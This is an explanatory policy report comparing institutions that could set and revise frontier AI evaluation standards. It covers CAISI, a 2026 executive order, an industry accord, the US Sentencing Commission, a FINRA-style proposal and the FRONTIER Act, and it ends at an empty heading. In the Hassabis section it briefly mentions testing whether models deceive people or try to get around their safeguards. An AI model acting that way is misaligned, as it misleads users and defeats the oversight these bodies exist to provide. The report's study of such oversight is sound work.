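# Institutional design for bodies that set and update AI evaluation standards

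## What does setting an AI evaluation standard involve, and who does it now?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be pushed into doing. An evaluation standard specifies in writing which tests to run, how to run them, and how to report and judge the results. Developers, governments and outside testers all evaluate frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time. Laws that need a more precise definition rely on benchmark scores, the developer's size or the computing power used in training. These evaluators mostly follow their own specifications, and no US federal statute authorizes a public body to impose a common one on frontier developers.

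Several proposals would give the job of setting AI evaluation standards to a single institution that writes rules, collects data and administers guidelines. Such a body would be a hybrid, because governments often divide those functions among several offices. The US Sentencing Commission, for example, is a hybrid that writes the guidelines federal judges consult when sentencing offenders and collects data on the sentences they impose. Critics of a hybrid body for AI say that it would breach the separation of powers or give public power to industry. Some object that nobody elected the experts who would decide how much risk is acceptable. The strength of these objections depends a good deal on what the work involves.

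### One standard, from risk to revision

A body might, for example, want a standard for the risk that a model helps someone break into computer systems. "Help with cyberattacks" is too broad to test, because it covers both a teenager who wants a convincing phishing email and a skilled team looking for unknown flaws in software. The body has to specify an attacker, a target and a kind of help. To choose these sensibly, it needs incident reports from companies that have suffered break-ins and test results from earlier models, so it has to start collecting data before it drafts the standard.

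The drafters next design the tests. They might choose a hundred simulated networks, each with a planted weakness, and have the model try to break in. They must also decide which tools the model has, how much time and computing power it may use, how many attempts it gets, and whether the developer's safeguards are switched on. Testing with the safeguards on measures roughly what an ordinary user could obtain, while testing with them off measures what the model can do without them. The latter matters most for open-weight models, since anyone can download those and remove the safeguards. Putting these choices in writing is rule-making, and running the tests and keeping the results is again data collection.

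*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows the kind of results an evaluation produces. In it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, found that the open-weight Chinese model had cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model about four months older, and a mixed record on safeguards and security. CAISI's parent agency, NIST (2026), released a chart of overall capability with the findings. On the chart's scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. So if one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points above it has odds of ten to one, or about 91%.

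A comparison like that ranks a model against its peers but doesn't show how much capability is too much. For that, the body needs a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which further duties or restrictions begin. Suppose the threshold is two successful break-ins in ten attempts at the hardest simulated network. A model that succeeds one time in five on average would still fall below it by chance in about 38% of such test rounds. More attempts would estimate the success rate more precisely but cost more. The drafters would still have to judge whether the risk at one success in five is the right place to set the threshold, because test results can't settle that.

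If a model crosses the threshold, a release standard sets out what its developer must do next. This is a rule or guideline stating what results or safeguards a model needs before deployment. Ours might call for the developer to show that its safeguards stop nearly all attack requests, or to give the model to defenders of hospitals and power grids some weeks before everyone else. A rule binds every developer it covers, while a guideline either advises or binds unless the developer gives a reason for departing from it. The part of the work that most resembles judging is guideline administration, which involves checking each set of results against the text, answering developers' questions about borderline cases, and recording who departed from the guideline and why.

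The standard also goes out of date when test tasks leak into training data, new models solve all hundred networks, or criminals use a model in a way the tests never covered. The body needs data to notice these problems, and then has to redraft the standard, which is rule-making. The practical case for a hybrid body is largely that the people who see the results and the departures from the standard are well placed to see what is wrong with it. But they also have the most reason to defend a text they wrote themselves.

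### CAISI

The US office closest to this work is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the change as a break with regulation carried out "under the guise of national security", but the office's work changed less than the rhetoric did. CAISI's tasks were to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, help industry write voluntary standards, sign voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks.

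By November 2026 the office had a third name, because President Trump had ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists almost the same tasks, with "SI" in place of "AI". The older name, CAISI, is still more familiar.

On paper, CAISI already does a little of everything a hybrid body would do, but all of it is voluntary. It gets access to models through agreements, which OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2024 and renegotiated in May 2026, when Google, Microsoft and xAI also signed up, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models, which is a substantial record for an office with so little money. Transformer's *Making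 CAISI the AI agency we need* put its funds for 2026 at about $15 million, from a $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The UK's AI Security Institute has several times as much.

No statute establishes CAISI's role, so the administration of the day can change the office's leadership, publications and reporting lines more or less at will, and during 2026 it changed all three. In June, a House committee advanced a bill that would establish the role in statute, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

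The leadership changed first. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, four days after he took over as head. He had moved across the country and given up Anthropic equity to take the job. Tom's Hardware, citing the Washington Post, attributed the removal to White House concern about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. The department said it expected to name a new director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November.

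On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out a new executive order; Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the story. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked two White House officials to let CAISI publish, in a letter that Senator Budd's office (2026) released on 30 June. The pause was not total, since an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, came out on 17 July, but in November it was the only assessment listed under the centre's news. That would fit a policy of publishing on Chinese models but not American ones, though a single report is weak evidence.

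The reporting line changed last. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics quoted in the story feared that politics would influence the centre's findings, or that the centre would soften them to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. They have a point about prominence. CAISI had apparently tested one of Anthropic's most capable models before the Commerce Department restricted access to them in June, but according to Transformer, its evaluations had little influence on the outcome.

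### Executive Order 14409 and its testing framework

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), led to the publishing pause. Trump signed it on 2 June, and it came close to creating the kind of evaluation standard imagined above, though only for one risk, cyber capability. It gave a group of departments 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process and settle the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides that threshold. NIST's director has a consulting role. The order doesn't mention CAISI, which is limited to unclassified evaluations.

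The order sets no release standard. No test result obliges a developer to hold a model back, and nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. A developer whose model crosses the threshold may choose to give the government access for up to 30 days and to help select the "trusted partners" who will have the model early. This period ends when the model is released to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, which may happen before the public launch, although news reports often describe it as access 30 days before release.

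The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, or the review might be too short to find the danger. The order also provided no new funding. Its defenders can answer that the voluntary scheme was running within two months, which few mandatory schemes could match, and that developers have been willing to use it. OpenAI submitted its Astra model for review, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process productive.

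*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. They briefed companies on 4 August. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had seen no details before that meeting, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. In September, CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still confidential, and that neither the government nor the companies had to disclose the results or who had taken part.

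The framework still appears to be unpublished. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued four federal agencies to obtain the framework, the terms of participation and the names of the participants. The government handed over 132 pages, but they were almost entirely redacted (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 9 October, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) was still calling for public criteria for trusted partners and noted that "covered frontier model" had no public definition.

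There are decent reasons for some of this secrecy. A developer that knows the test tasks can train a model to pass them, and a detailed cyber benchmark might teach attackers something. The White House has argued that national-security tests can contain classified information, and a spokesperson quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* added that the government would not necessarily broadcast unclassified material either. Security is a good reason to withhold test items, but a much weaker reason to withhold the terms of participation or the criteria for choosing partners, which a developer outside the August briefing would need to decide whether to join.

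The Federation of American Scientists also complained that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check on errors. The order has the director set the threshold, but specifies only that developers may engage "the Federal Government" to find out whether a particular model qualifies. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders can't tell who decides whether a model qualifies.

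### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. These controls are meant to cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and keep models from breaking into systems on their own. Each company also promised to have an internal team check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator assess them, and an independent board committee oversee the whole process. Hindustan Times noted in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, so the signatories do not match the five developers that have agreements with CAISI.

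The Accord isn't legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text, which IANS quoted at length in *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, leaves open whether the steps should one day become law. In a less conspicuous passage, which is the important one for who sets standards, the companies agree to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) that such meetings might raise antitrust concerns.

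The signatories agreed to deadlines when they met US officials on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have "minimum internal standards" in place by 31 January 2027. Their board committees will aim to meet by the January date to review compliance. The companies will therefore choose the auditors who check their controls. In November, the Associated Press reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance with the accord.

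## How does a sentencing commission combine the same functions?

Before 1987, each federal judge in the United States followed their own standards in sentencing, much as each frontier developer now follows its own evaluation standards. Where a statute allowed up to twenty years in prison, a judge could choose almost any term up to that limit, and people with similar records who had committed similar crimes received very different sentences. Marvin Frankel, a federal district judge, proposed a national commission to develop common norms. Congress created the US Sentencing Commission in the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, and the commission's first guidelines took effect on 1 November 1987. By June 2023, judges had sentenced more than 1.9 million defendants under the guidelines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Review of Proposed Amendments to the U.S. Sentencing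 Guidelines* (2023).

A sentencing guideline converts the facts of a case into a range of months. The judge works out an offence level from the crime and its details, places the defendant in a criminal history category, and looks up the range in a table. At offence level 26, for example, a defendant in the lowest history category faces 63 to 78 months. By law, the top of a range can't exceed the bottom by more than 25% or six months, whichever is greater, except for the longest sentences.

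### Members and staff

The president appoints the Commission's seven voting members, and the Senate confirms them. At least three must be federal judges, and no more than four may belong to the same party. They serve staggered six-year terms, and under the U.S. Code (2011) the president may remove them only for neglect of duty, malfeasance or other good cause. The Attorney General or a representative sits with them but has no vote. The Commission belongs to the judicial branch, which is unusual for a body that writes rules, but the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in *Mistretta v. United States* in 1989.

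The safeguards against political control are weaker than they look. An amendment needs four votes, so four members of one party can pass it alone. Because terms are staggered, two or three seats should open every two years, which lets a president fill four or five of the seven in a single term. Congress can also change the membership rules. In 2003 it replaced the requirement of at least three judges with a limit of at most three, and it didn't restore the minimum until 2008.

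The U.S. Sentencing Commission's roughly 100 staff do all three jobs of a hybrid body in separate offices, which its *Organization* page describes. Lawyers in the Office of General Counsel draft the guidelines and run the yearly amendment cycle. The Office of Research and Data turns court records into a database. The Office of Education and Sentencing Practice teaches judges, probation officers and lawyers to apply the guidelines, and answers their questions through a helpline.

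Judges, not the Commission, sentence people under the guidelines, and appeal courts review how judges apply them. A body that wrote AI evaluation standards, ran the tests and ruled on the results would hold more power than the Commission does.

### From court records to amendments

The cycle starts when a court sends the Commission its records of a case. Within 30 days of a judgment, it must send the judgment, the charges, any plea agreement, the presentence report and a written statement of reasons, which has to explain any departure from the guideline range. Staff enter the details into the database and publish yearly files with the offenders' identities removed. Bodies that work with the guidelines must also each send the Commission a written assessment at least once a year. These are the Justice Department's criminal division, the federal prison and probation services, the judges' national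 body and the public defenders.

In June the Commission usually publishes its proposed priorities and asks for comments, and in August it settles the list. It then does research and consults. Around January it publishes draft amendments and takes more comments, often with hearings, and the members vote in April. The law requires this notice and comment, the procedure by which a US agency publishes a draft rule and considers the public's responses before adopting it. But the Commission sets most of the calendar itself. *Amending the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines* (Sidhu and Wilhelm, 2025) explains that the Commission built its schedule around two statutory dates. Amendments must reach Congress by 1 May and take effect no later than 1 November. Congress must also have at least 180 days to review them, and 180 days from 1 May is 28 October, only four days before the November deadline.

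The latest cycle followed this pattern closely. According to its *Federal Register Notice* (2026), the U.S. Sentencing Commission published proposals on 19 December 2025 and 6 February 2026, held hearings on 17 February and 9 March, and sent the amendments to Congress on 30 April, to take effect on 1 November. Its chair, Judge Carlton Reeves, said that thousands of pages of public comment and the commission's own data had informed the amendments.

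The amendments take effect unless Congress passes a law to stop them, and there is no fast-track procedure for doing so. From 1987 to 2024 the Commission proposed more than 800 amendments, and Congress rejected two. That could mean the Commission's work is good, or that the default makes rejection too hard. But the count also understates Congress's influence. Congress has ordered the Commission by statute to revisit guidelines dozens of times, on subjects from identity theft to border tunnels. The Congressional Research Service also noted that the two bodies can confer before the Commission submits anything, which would keep it from submitting some proposals that Congress would reject.

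### The crack cocaine guidelines

Both rejections came in 1995, and one concerned crack cocaine. In 1986 Congress had set minimum sentences for drug trafficking by weight. Five grams of crack or 500 grams of powder cocaine brought at least five years in prison, and 50 grams of crack or 5,000 grams of powder brought at least ten. The Commission applied this 100-to-1 ratio to every quantity in its guidelines, although the statute set only those two thresholds.

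The U.S. Sentencing Commission soon had doubts about the ratio. In December 1992, and again a year later, it asked the public whether the law should treat crack and powder cocaine differently. By 1995 its members agreed unanimously that the ratio should be replaced, but they split 4–3 on changing it to 1 to 1. The Commission sent that change to Congress on 1 May in a package of 27 amendments. Congress rejected it, along with an amendment on money laundering, in *Public Law 104-38* (1995), which President Clinton signed on 30 October, two days before the package was due to take effect.

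In the law, Congress also instructed the Commission that its next proposal should generally give a crack dealer a longer sentence than someone who sold the same amount of powder. Congress, as the elected body, prevailed in a disagreement about how much worse crack was, which is partly a moral judgement. It had not found a mistake in the Commission's data.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's next amendment, twelve years later, was much more modest. The Commission held hearings in November 2006 and March 2007, where police, judges, defence lawyers, doctors and social scientists gave evidence. Staff updated the sentencing data, reviewed research on dependency and prenatal effects, and surveyed state laws. The members again concluded that the ratio undermined the aims of the 1984 Act. This time they worked around the statute, and *Amendment 706* lowered the offence levels for crack by two.

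For five grams of crack, the range for a defendant in the lowest criminal history category fell from 63–78 months to 51–63. For 50 grams, it fell from 121–151 months to 97–121. The new ranges included the statutory minimums of 60 and 120 months, whereas the old ones had started just above them. Using their model for forecasting prison numbers, the Commission's staff predicted that the change would affect 69.7% of crack cases and cut the average crack sentence by about 12%, from 121 months to 106. The Commission called the amendment an interim measure and conceded that cocaine policy was ultimately up to Congress. Congress let the amendment take effect on 1 November 2007.

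The U.S. Sentencing Commission still had to decide whether people already in prison should benefit. In October, three staff members, Schmitt, Reedt and Cohen (2007), estimated the effects for the commissioners in *Analysis of the Impact of the Crack Cocaine Amendment If Made Retroactive*. On 11 December the commissioners voted unanimously to let eligible prisoners apply for shorter sentences. Among its reasons, the commission cited the analysis's finding that a substantial number of cases qualified, and said that courts could apply a two-level change without much difficulty.

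The hybrid worked here as its designers hoped. The same institution noticed a problem in its records, redrafted the text and estimated the effects. But the process was slow and the gain was limited. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Sentencing Commission’s Decision on Retroactivity of the Crack Cocaine Amendment* reports that guideline sentences for crack had been three to six times as long as those for equal amounts of powder, and were still two to five times as long after the amendment. Congress didn't change the statutory ratio until 2010, when it settled on 18 to 1.

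### *Booker* and the force of a guideline

Until 2005 the guidelines bound judges, who could depart from them only on limited grounds. Judges also decided many of the facts that set the sentencing range, such as the weight of drugs involved, and so could raise the sentence above what the jury's verdict alone allowed. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that this violated the constitutional right to a jury trial. The Court struck out the provision that made the guidelines mandatory, rather than requiring juries to find all those facts. The Congressional Research Service's *Sentencing Levels for Crack and Powder Cocaine* (2008) describes the resulting guidelines as "now only advisory".

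Judges have sentenced outside the range more often since then, but they must still calculate and consider it, and in 2023 the Congressional Research Service described the guidelines as the anchor for federal sentencing. Courts must also still report their reasons, and because judges are freer to leave the range, the Commission has more explained departures to learn from.

Another dispute concerns the commentary that the Commission publishes to explain its guidelines. The Supreme Court held in *Stinson v. United States* (1993) that courts must generally defer to this commentary. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, a civil liberties group, objects in *NCLA to SCOTUS* (2026) that the Commission can use commentary to lengthen sentences without the public comment or congressional review that a guideline needs. The Commission has often sent commentary changes to Congress with its other amendments,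 as it did in 1995 and 2026, but the objection is that it can choose not to.

The Court heard a challenge to this deference, *Beaird v. United States*, on 13 October 2026. *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary* (Bantz, 2026) reported that the justices appeared sceptical and that some wondered whether thousands of prisoners would ask for new sentences if the challenge succeeded. An AI body would face a similar problem whenever its staff answered a developer's question about a borderline result, because enough of these answers would form a second set of standards on which nobody had been able to comment.

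### Vacancies, monitoring and openness

The Commission's worst failure was that it couldn't amend its guidelines for more than three years. An amendment needs four votes however many seats are empty, and the Commission had no quorum from the end of 2018 until August 2022, when the Senate confirmed seven new members at once. From the start of 2021 its only voting member was Judge Charles Breyer, the acting chair. Breyer (2022) described the consequences in a letter to Senate leaders. The First Step Act, which Congress passed in December 2018, had made it easier for prisoners to seek early release on compassionate grounds, but the Commission couldn't update its guidance to match. It also couldn't resolve disagreements between appeal courts about what some guidelines meant. In two cases, Supreme Court justices remarked on the need for a working Commission.

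Vacancies at the top of the U.S. Sentencing Commission stopped it from writing rules, but its research and data collection continued. When the new members arrived, the commission's *Acting Chair Judge Charles Breyer, Incoming Chair Judge Carlton W. Reeves Applaud* (2022) credited Breyer's leadership with reports on recidivism, fentanyl, firearms and compassionate release. At a body that sets AI standards, staff could spend three and a half years watching a test go out of date with no power to replace it.

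*AI in Criminal Justice* (Astrachan, Kharel and colleagues, 2026), a report by nine students in a Stanford Law School policy class, describes other weaknesses. One interviewee said that the Commission had historically struggled with its duty to monitor how the guidelines work in practice, but this is one person's view, and the report doesn't measure the shortfall. The report's point about openness is firmer. The Commission is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act and from the Sunshine Act, which opens many agencies' meetings to the public. It still holds hearings and releases large datasets, but it no longer lets any interested party sit in on its meetings, as it once did. The students concluded that an AI body might need openness requirements written into law.

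### North Carolina and Minnesota

State commissions show that the federal mix of members, staff and powers is only one option. North Carolina's commission dates from 1990 and became permanent in 1996. It has about ten staff and 29 members, including judges, prosecutors, public defenders and people who have been in prison. The governor, the chief justice and the leaders of both legislative chambers share the appointments, so no single official can fill the commission or leave it empty. State law requires all its meetings to be open to the public. It has less power than the federal commission because its recommendations need the approval of the legislature and the governor's signature, whereas federal proposals take effect if Congress does nothing.

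Minnesota created the first state commission in 1978. Astrachan and colleagues counted thirteen members, including a crime victims' representative and someone who has completed a sentence. Its guidelines bind the courts, although judges can depart from them, and staff treat a high rate of departures as a sign that a guideline may be wrong rather than as misconduct by judges. The commission usually meets monthly and has no fixed season for amendments, so it can in principle respond sooner than the federal body. But it is slowed by having to gather records from separate court, probation and prison systems that don't work together, and staff sometimes have to phone a judge to find out what a sentence was. A new AI body could avoid some of that by setting a common reporting format before the first results came in. Congress didn't set one for federal courts until 2006.

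### The Stanford comparison

The students mainly asked what kind of public institution should guide police, prosecutors and courts in using AI. They considered tools such as software that drafts police reports, not frontier models. They judged four kinds of institution qualitatively against six criteria. The advisory committees they studied give federal agencies outside advice. The legislative agencies were the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, and the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which studied new technology for Congress until it lost its funding in 1995. The table condenses the students' assessments.

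| Criterion | Advisory committees | Legislative agencies | Sentencing commissions | Congressional committees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of starting | High | GAO already exists | Low: needs a statute and steady funds | High for a subcommittee, low for a joint committee |
| Expertise | Broad membership, few staff | Deep at OTA, more general at GAO | Strong, with permanent researchers | Subcommittees know law better than technology; joint committees have specialists |
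| Openness | High | Published reports | High, but partly by custom | Public hearings or reports |
| Stability | Low: charters last two years | GAO has lasted, OTA did not | High, apart from vacancies | Low for a subcommittee, high for a joint committee |
| Influence on policy | Depends on the agency advised | Agencies must respond to GAO | High, without enforcement powers | Subcommittees can draft laws; joint committees advise |
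| Speed of response | Fairly quick | Thorough but often slow | Regular revision | Quick for a subcommittee, slow for a joint committee |

No model did well on everything. Astrachan and colleagues thought that sentencing commissions came closest to a balance but were hard to create, and they favoured borrowing features from several models. They also doubted that an AI body could sit in the judicial branch. The Commission sits in that branch because people regarded sentencing as a judge's job, and few would say that of AI.

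The comparison slightly favors commissions. All three that the students examined have lasted for decades, while their other cases included OTA and a forensic science committee that lasted only four years. Commissions might have rated lower for stability if the sample had included one that was abolished.

The body they had in mind would also have an easier job than one for frontier AI. In *AI in Criminal Justice*, a post about the project, Wroblewski (2026), one of their instructors, wanted it to evaluate high-impact tools, publish the findings, develop benchmarks and testing protocols, and coordinate incident reports. Most of that could appear in a proposal for frontier models. But this body would write for the police departments and courts that buy or use the tools, which would mostly welcome the help, whereas a release standard has to restrain the company selling the product.

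### How far the analogy reaches

Some of the Commission's design would transfer easily to an AI body, because it works whether there are few cases or many. The body could publish its drafts, require written reasons for departures, give the legislature a fixed period in which to reject an amendment, and leave individual decisions to someone else.

The Commission's method of learning from its cases is harder to copy. Its 1.9 million sentences average about 53,000 a year, many of them for the same few crimes. If judges depart from a guideline in 300 of 1,000 cases one year and 400 of 1,000 the next, the staff can be confident that something has changed, because chance would almost never produce so large a rise. But if developers depart from a release guideline for three of ten models one year and four of ten the next, the staff would learn almost nothing. Even if the underlying rate had stayed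 at 30%, four or more departures would occur in about 35% of years. The models would also have changed in the meantime.

The shortage of releases is a less serious problem for the analogy than it sounds, because a tester can run one model thousands of times and also collect reports of real incidents. Repeated runs can measure a model's abilities quite precisely, but they can't show whether the threshold was in the right place. To judge that, the body needs to know what happened after different models, with different safeguards, were released. It would have to study each release closely, more like an air crash investigator than a statistician.

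Mistakes in AI standards can also be harder to reverse than mistakes in sentencing. In 2007 the Commission decided that its old guideline had been too harsh and let prisoners apply for shorter sentences, although they couldn't get back the years already served. If a standard wrongly allows the release of an open-weight model, nobody can recall the copies. The federal timetable, about 17 months from proposed priorities to an amendment in force, would also be slow compared with the pace of new models.

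The most important difference seems to be who applies the text. A federal judge gains nothing from a longer or shorter sentence and hears from both prosecution and defence, and an appeal court may overturn the result. The Commission therefore has some reason to believe a judge's explanation for a departure. A developer explaining why it should release a model despite a bad test result has money at stake, and no opposing side has argued the case. To have records as useful as the Commission's, an AI body would need to get the reasons from someone other than the developer, or at least let someone else challenge them.

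## What bodies have been proposed for frontier AI?

Almost everyone who proposed a body for frontier AI in 2026 wanted someone other than the developer to check its models, but they disagreed about who. Some would have the industry fund a private regulator, some would license private assessors, and others would give a government agency final authority. That choice largely determines who writes the standard and whether a bad test result can stop a release.

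### Hassabis's Standards Body

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay calling for a US-led Standards Body. He modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Most of the money would probably come from industry, because the body would have to hire top researchers and pay for large-scale testing.

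The body would write the tests and work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to run them. It would also decide which models count as frontier models, using benchmarks it chose. Developers would help design the tests at first, but Hassabis wanted the body to become skilled enough to write its own held-out tests, which developers never see. Besides hacking and biological threats, the tests could check whether models deceive people or try to get around their safeguards.

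Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would start by sharing models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. This requirement would cover foreign and open-weight models too. Hassabis also suggested that the body might coordinate a slowdown in development. This would give a private organisation a lot of power. He called the body "federally overseen" but didn't name an agency or explain who would decide that the tests were good enough to make compulsory.

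FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry under a government agency's supervision. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) lists its main jobs as making and enforcing rules, watching the markets for manipulation and insider trading, licensing securities professionals and resolving disputes. Members' fees fund this work. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so brokers can't avoid the rules by giving up their membership.

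FINRA files drafts of new rules with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that regulates the securities markets. The SEC publishes each draft for comment and usually has to approve it before it takes effect. It can also amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative. If FINRA finds that a broker made needless trades in a customer's account to earn commissions, it can bring a case before a panel and then fine, suspend or bar the broker. The broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. FINRA writes the rules, collects the data and decides cases, which is more than the Sentencing Commission does, but the SEC can overrule it at almost every step.

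Hassabis's best argument for copying this model is that an industry-funded body could pay market salaries and replace outdated tests without waiting for Congress. CAISI has a small budget and must compete for researchers and computing power with the companies it tests. The idea was popular with executives whose companies it would regulate. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, endorsed it, while Sam Altman and Elon Musk each called it thoughtful. Their support would make the body easier to start, but it is little evidence of how strict the body would be.

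The analogy with FINRA is weakest on the number of member firms. FINRA has around 3,000, so it can risk offending any one of them. Only a handful of American companies build frontier models, and each would supply a large share of the body's money and expertise, which makes the usual objections to industry funding more serious. FINRA also spends most of its effort policing conduct, using records of an enormous number of trades as evidence. It seldom has to decide whether a new product is safe before it goes on sale, which would be the Standards Body's main job.

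For a while the idea looked likely to become policy. Hassabis told Axios that the signs from the administration were "very positive" and that he hoped to have the body working before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, two of whom had been senior AI officials in government, titled their response *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

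The Trump administration drafted an executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for companies with the most advanced models. The Information reported this, citing two people who had seen the draft, under the headline *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Even a signed order probably couldn't have forced developers to join, because brokers' duty to join FINRA comes from a statute. Under the accord that Trump and six companies signed in September, the companies meet to agree on standards, but no government agency oversees them as the SEC oversees FINRA. Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

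### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with two more members from each party. It would create the post of Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to be filled by the Commerce Secretary, with the power to make binding rules through notice and comment. But it would leave most testing to developers and private assessors, and most release decisions to developers.

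Under the bill, a developer's duties would grow with its size, measured by training compute, revenue and spending on AI. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report with each new model, covering the model's uses and restrictions and the results of any risk assessments. It would also have 72 hours to tell the Under Secretary about a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights. A large developer would also have to publish and follow a framework setting out its risk thresholds and how it decides whether to release a model. Each year it would have to hire an outside auditor to check that it had followed the framework.

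The yearly audit would check whether a developer had followed its own framework, but the auditor would have no duty to assess whether the framework was adequate. For example, if a framework barred the release only of models that succeed in more than nine out of ten simulated attacks, the auditor could confirm that the developer had kept to this limit without having to report that it was far too lax. The Under Secretary's rules would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which might prevent the worst cases.

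The bill would also require each of the very largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor licensed by the government. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, management and safeguards were adequate, including for models used only internally. It would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time so that the developer couldn't soften them first. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it planned to fix any weaknesses, and the IVO would have another seven to judge whether the plan was adequate. The developer would then send that judgement to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the original report.

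In practice the IVOs would write much of the evaluation standard. To get a licence, an applicant must submit a plan with its proposed benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the Under Secretary must find every part of it adequate. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for assessments, but two IVOs could still test for the same danger in ways that make their results impossible to compare. The bill gives them a common test of adequacy, that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. But it provides no scale for weighing, say, faster drug discovery against a small chance of a mass poisoning, so IVOs would have to make that judgement themselves.

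The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, argued that the AI industry's specialists have more expertise and capacity than the Commerce Department. The department would license the specialists and intervene only when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Competition could also improve the tests if IVOs built their reputations by finding dangers that others had missed. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* quoted Obernolte's argument that the bill concentrates on the largest developers and gives them clear rules.

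Competition could also lower standards, because each developer would choose and pay its own IVO and could move its business to a more lenient one. The bill's main defence against this is that the Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill makes IVOs immune from claims over catastrophic harm, except where someone can prove that an IVO's wilful misconduct caused a death or serious injury.

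Much would therefore depend on the Under Secretary's ability to spot a careless IVO. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticises the bill for doing little to set up the office responsible. The bill authorises no money for licensing or supervising IVOs, and the only fee developers would pay the government covers the cost of their registration. If Congress funded the new office as it has funded CAISI, a few dozen people might have to supervise the IVOs that assess some of the world's richest companies.

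A developer could apparently also reject an IVO's advice and release the model anyway. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond to a report, but none specifically for declining to make the recommended changes. The Under Secretary's rules might close that gap, since they must cover when corrective action is mandatory. In an emergency, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model, subject to federal court review.

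### An overseer for the auditors

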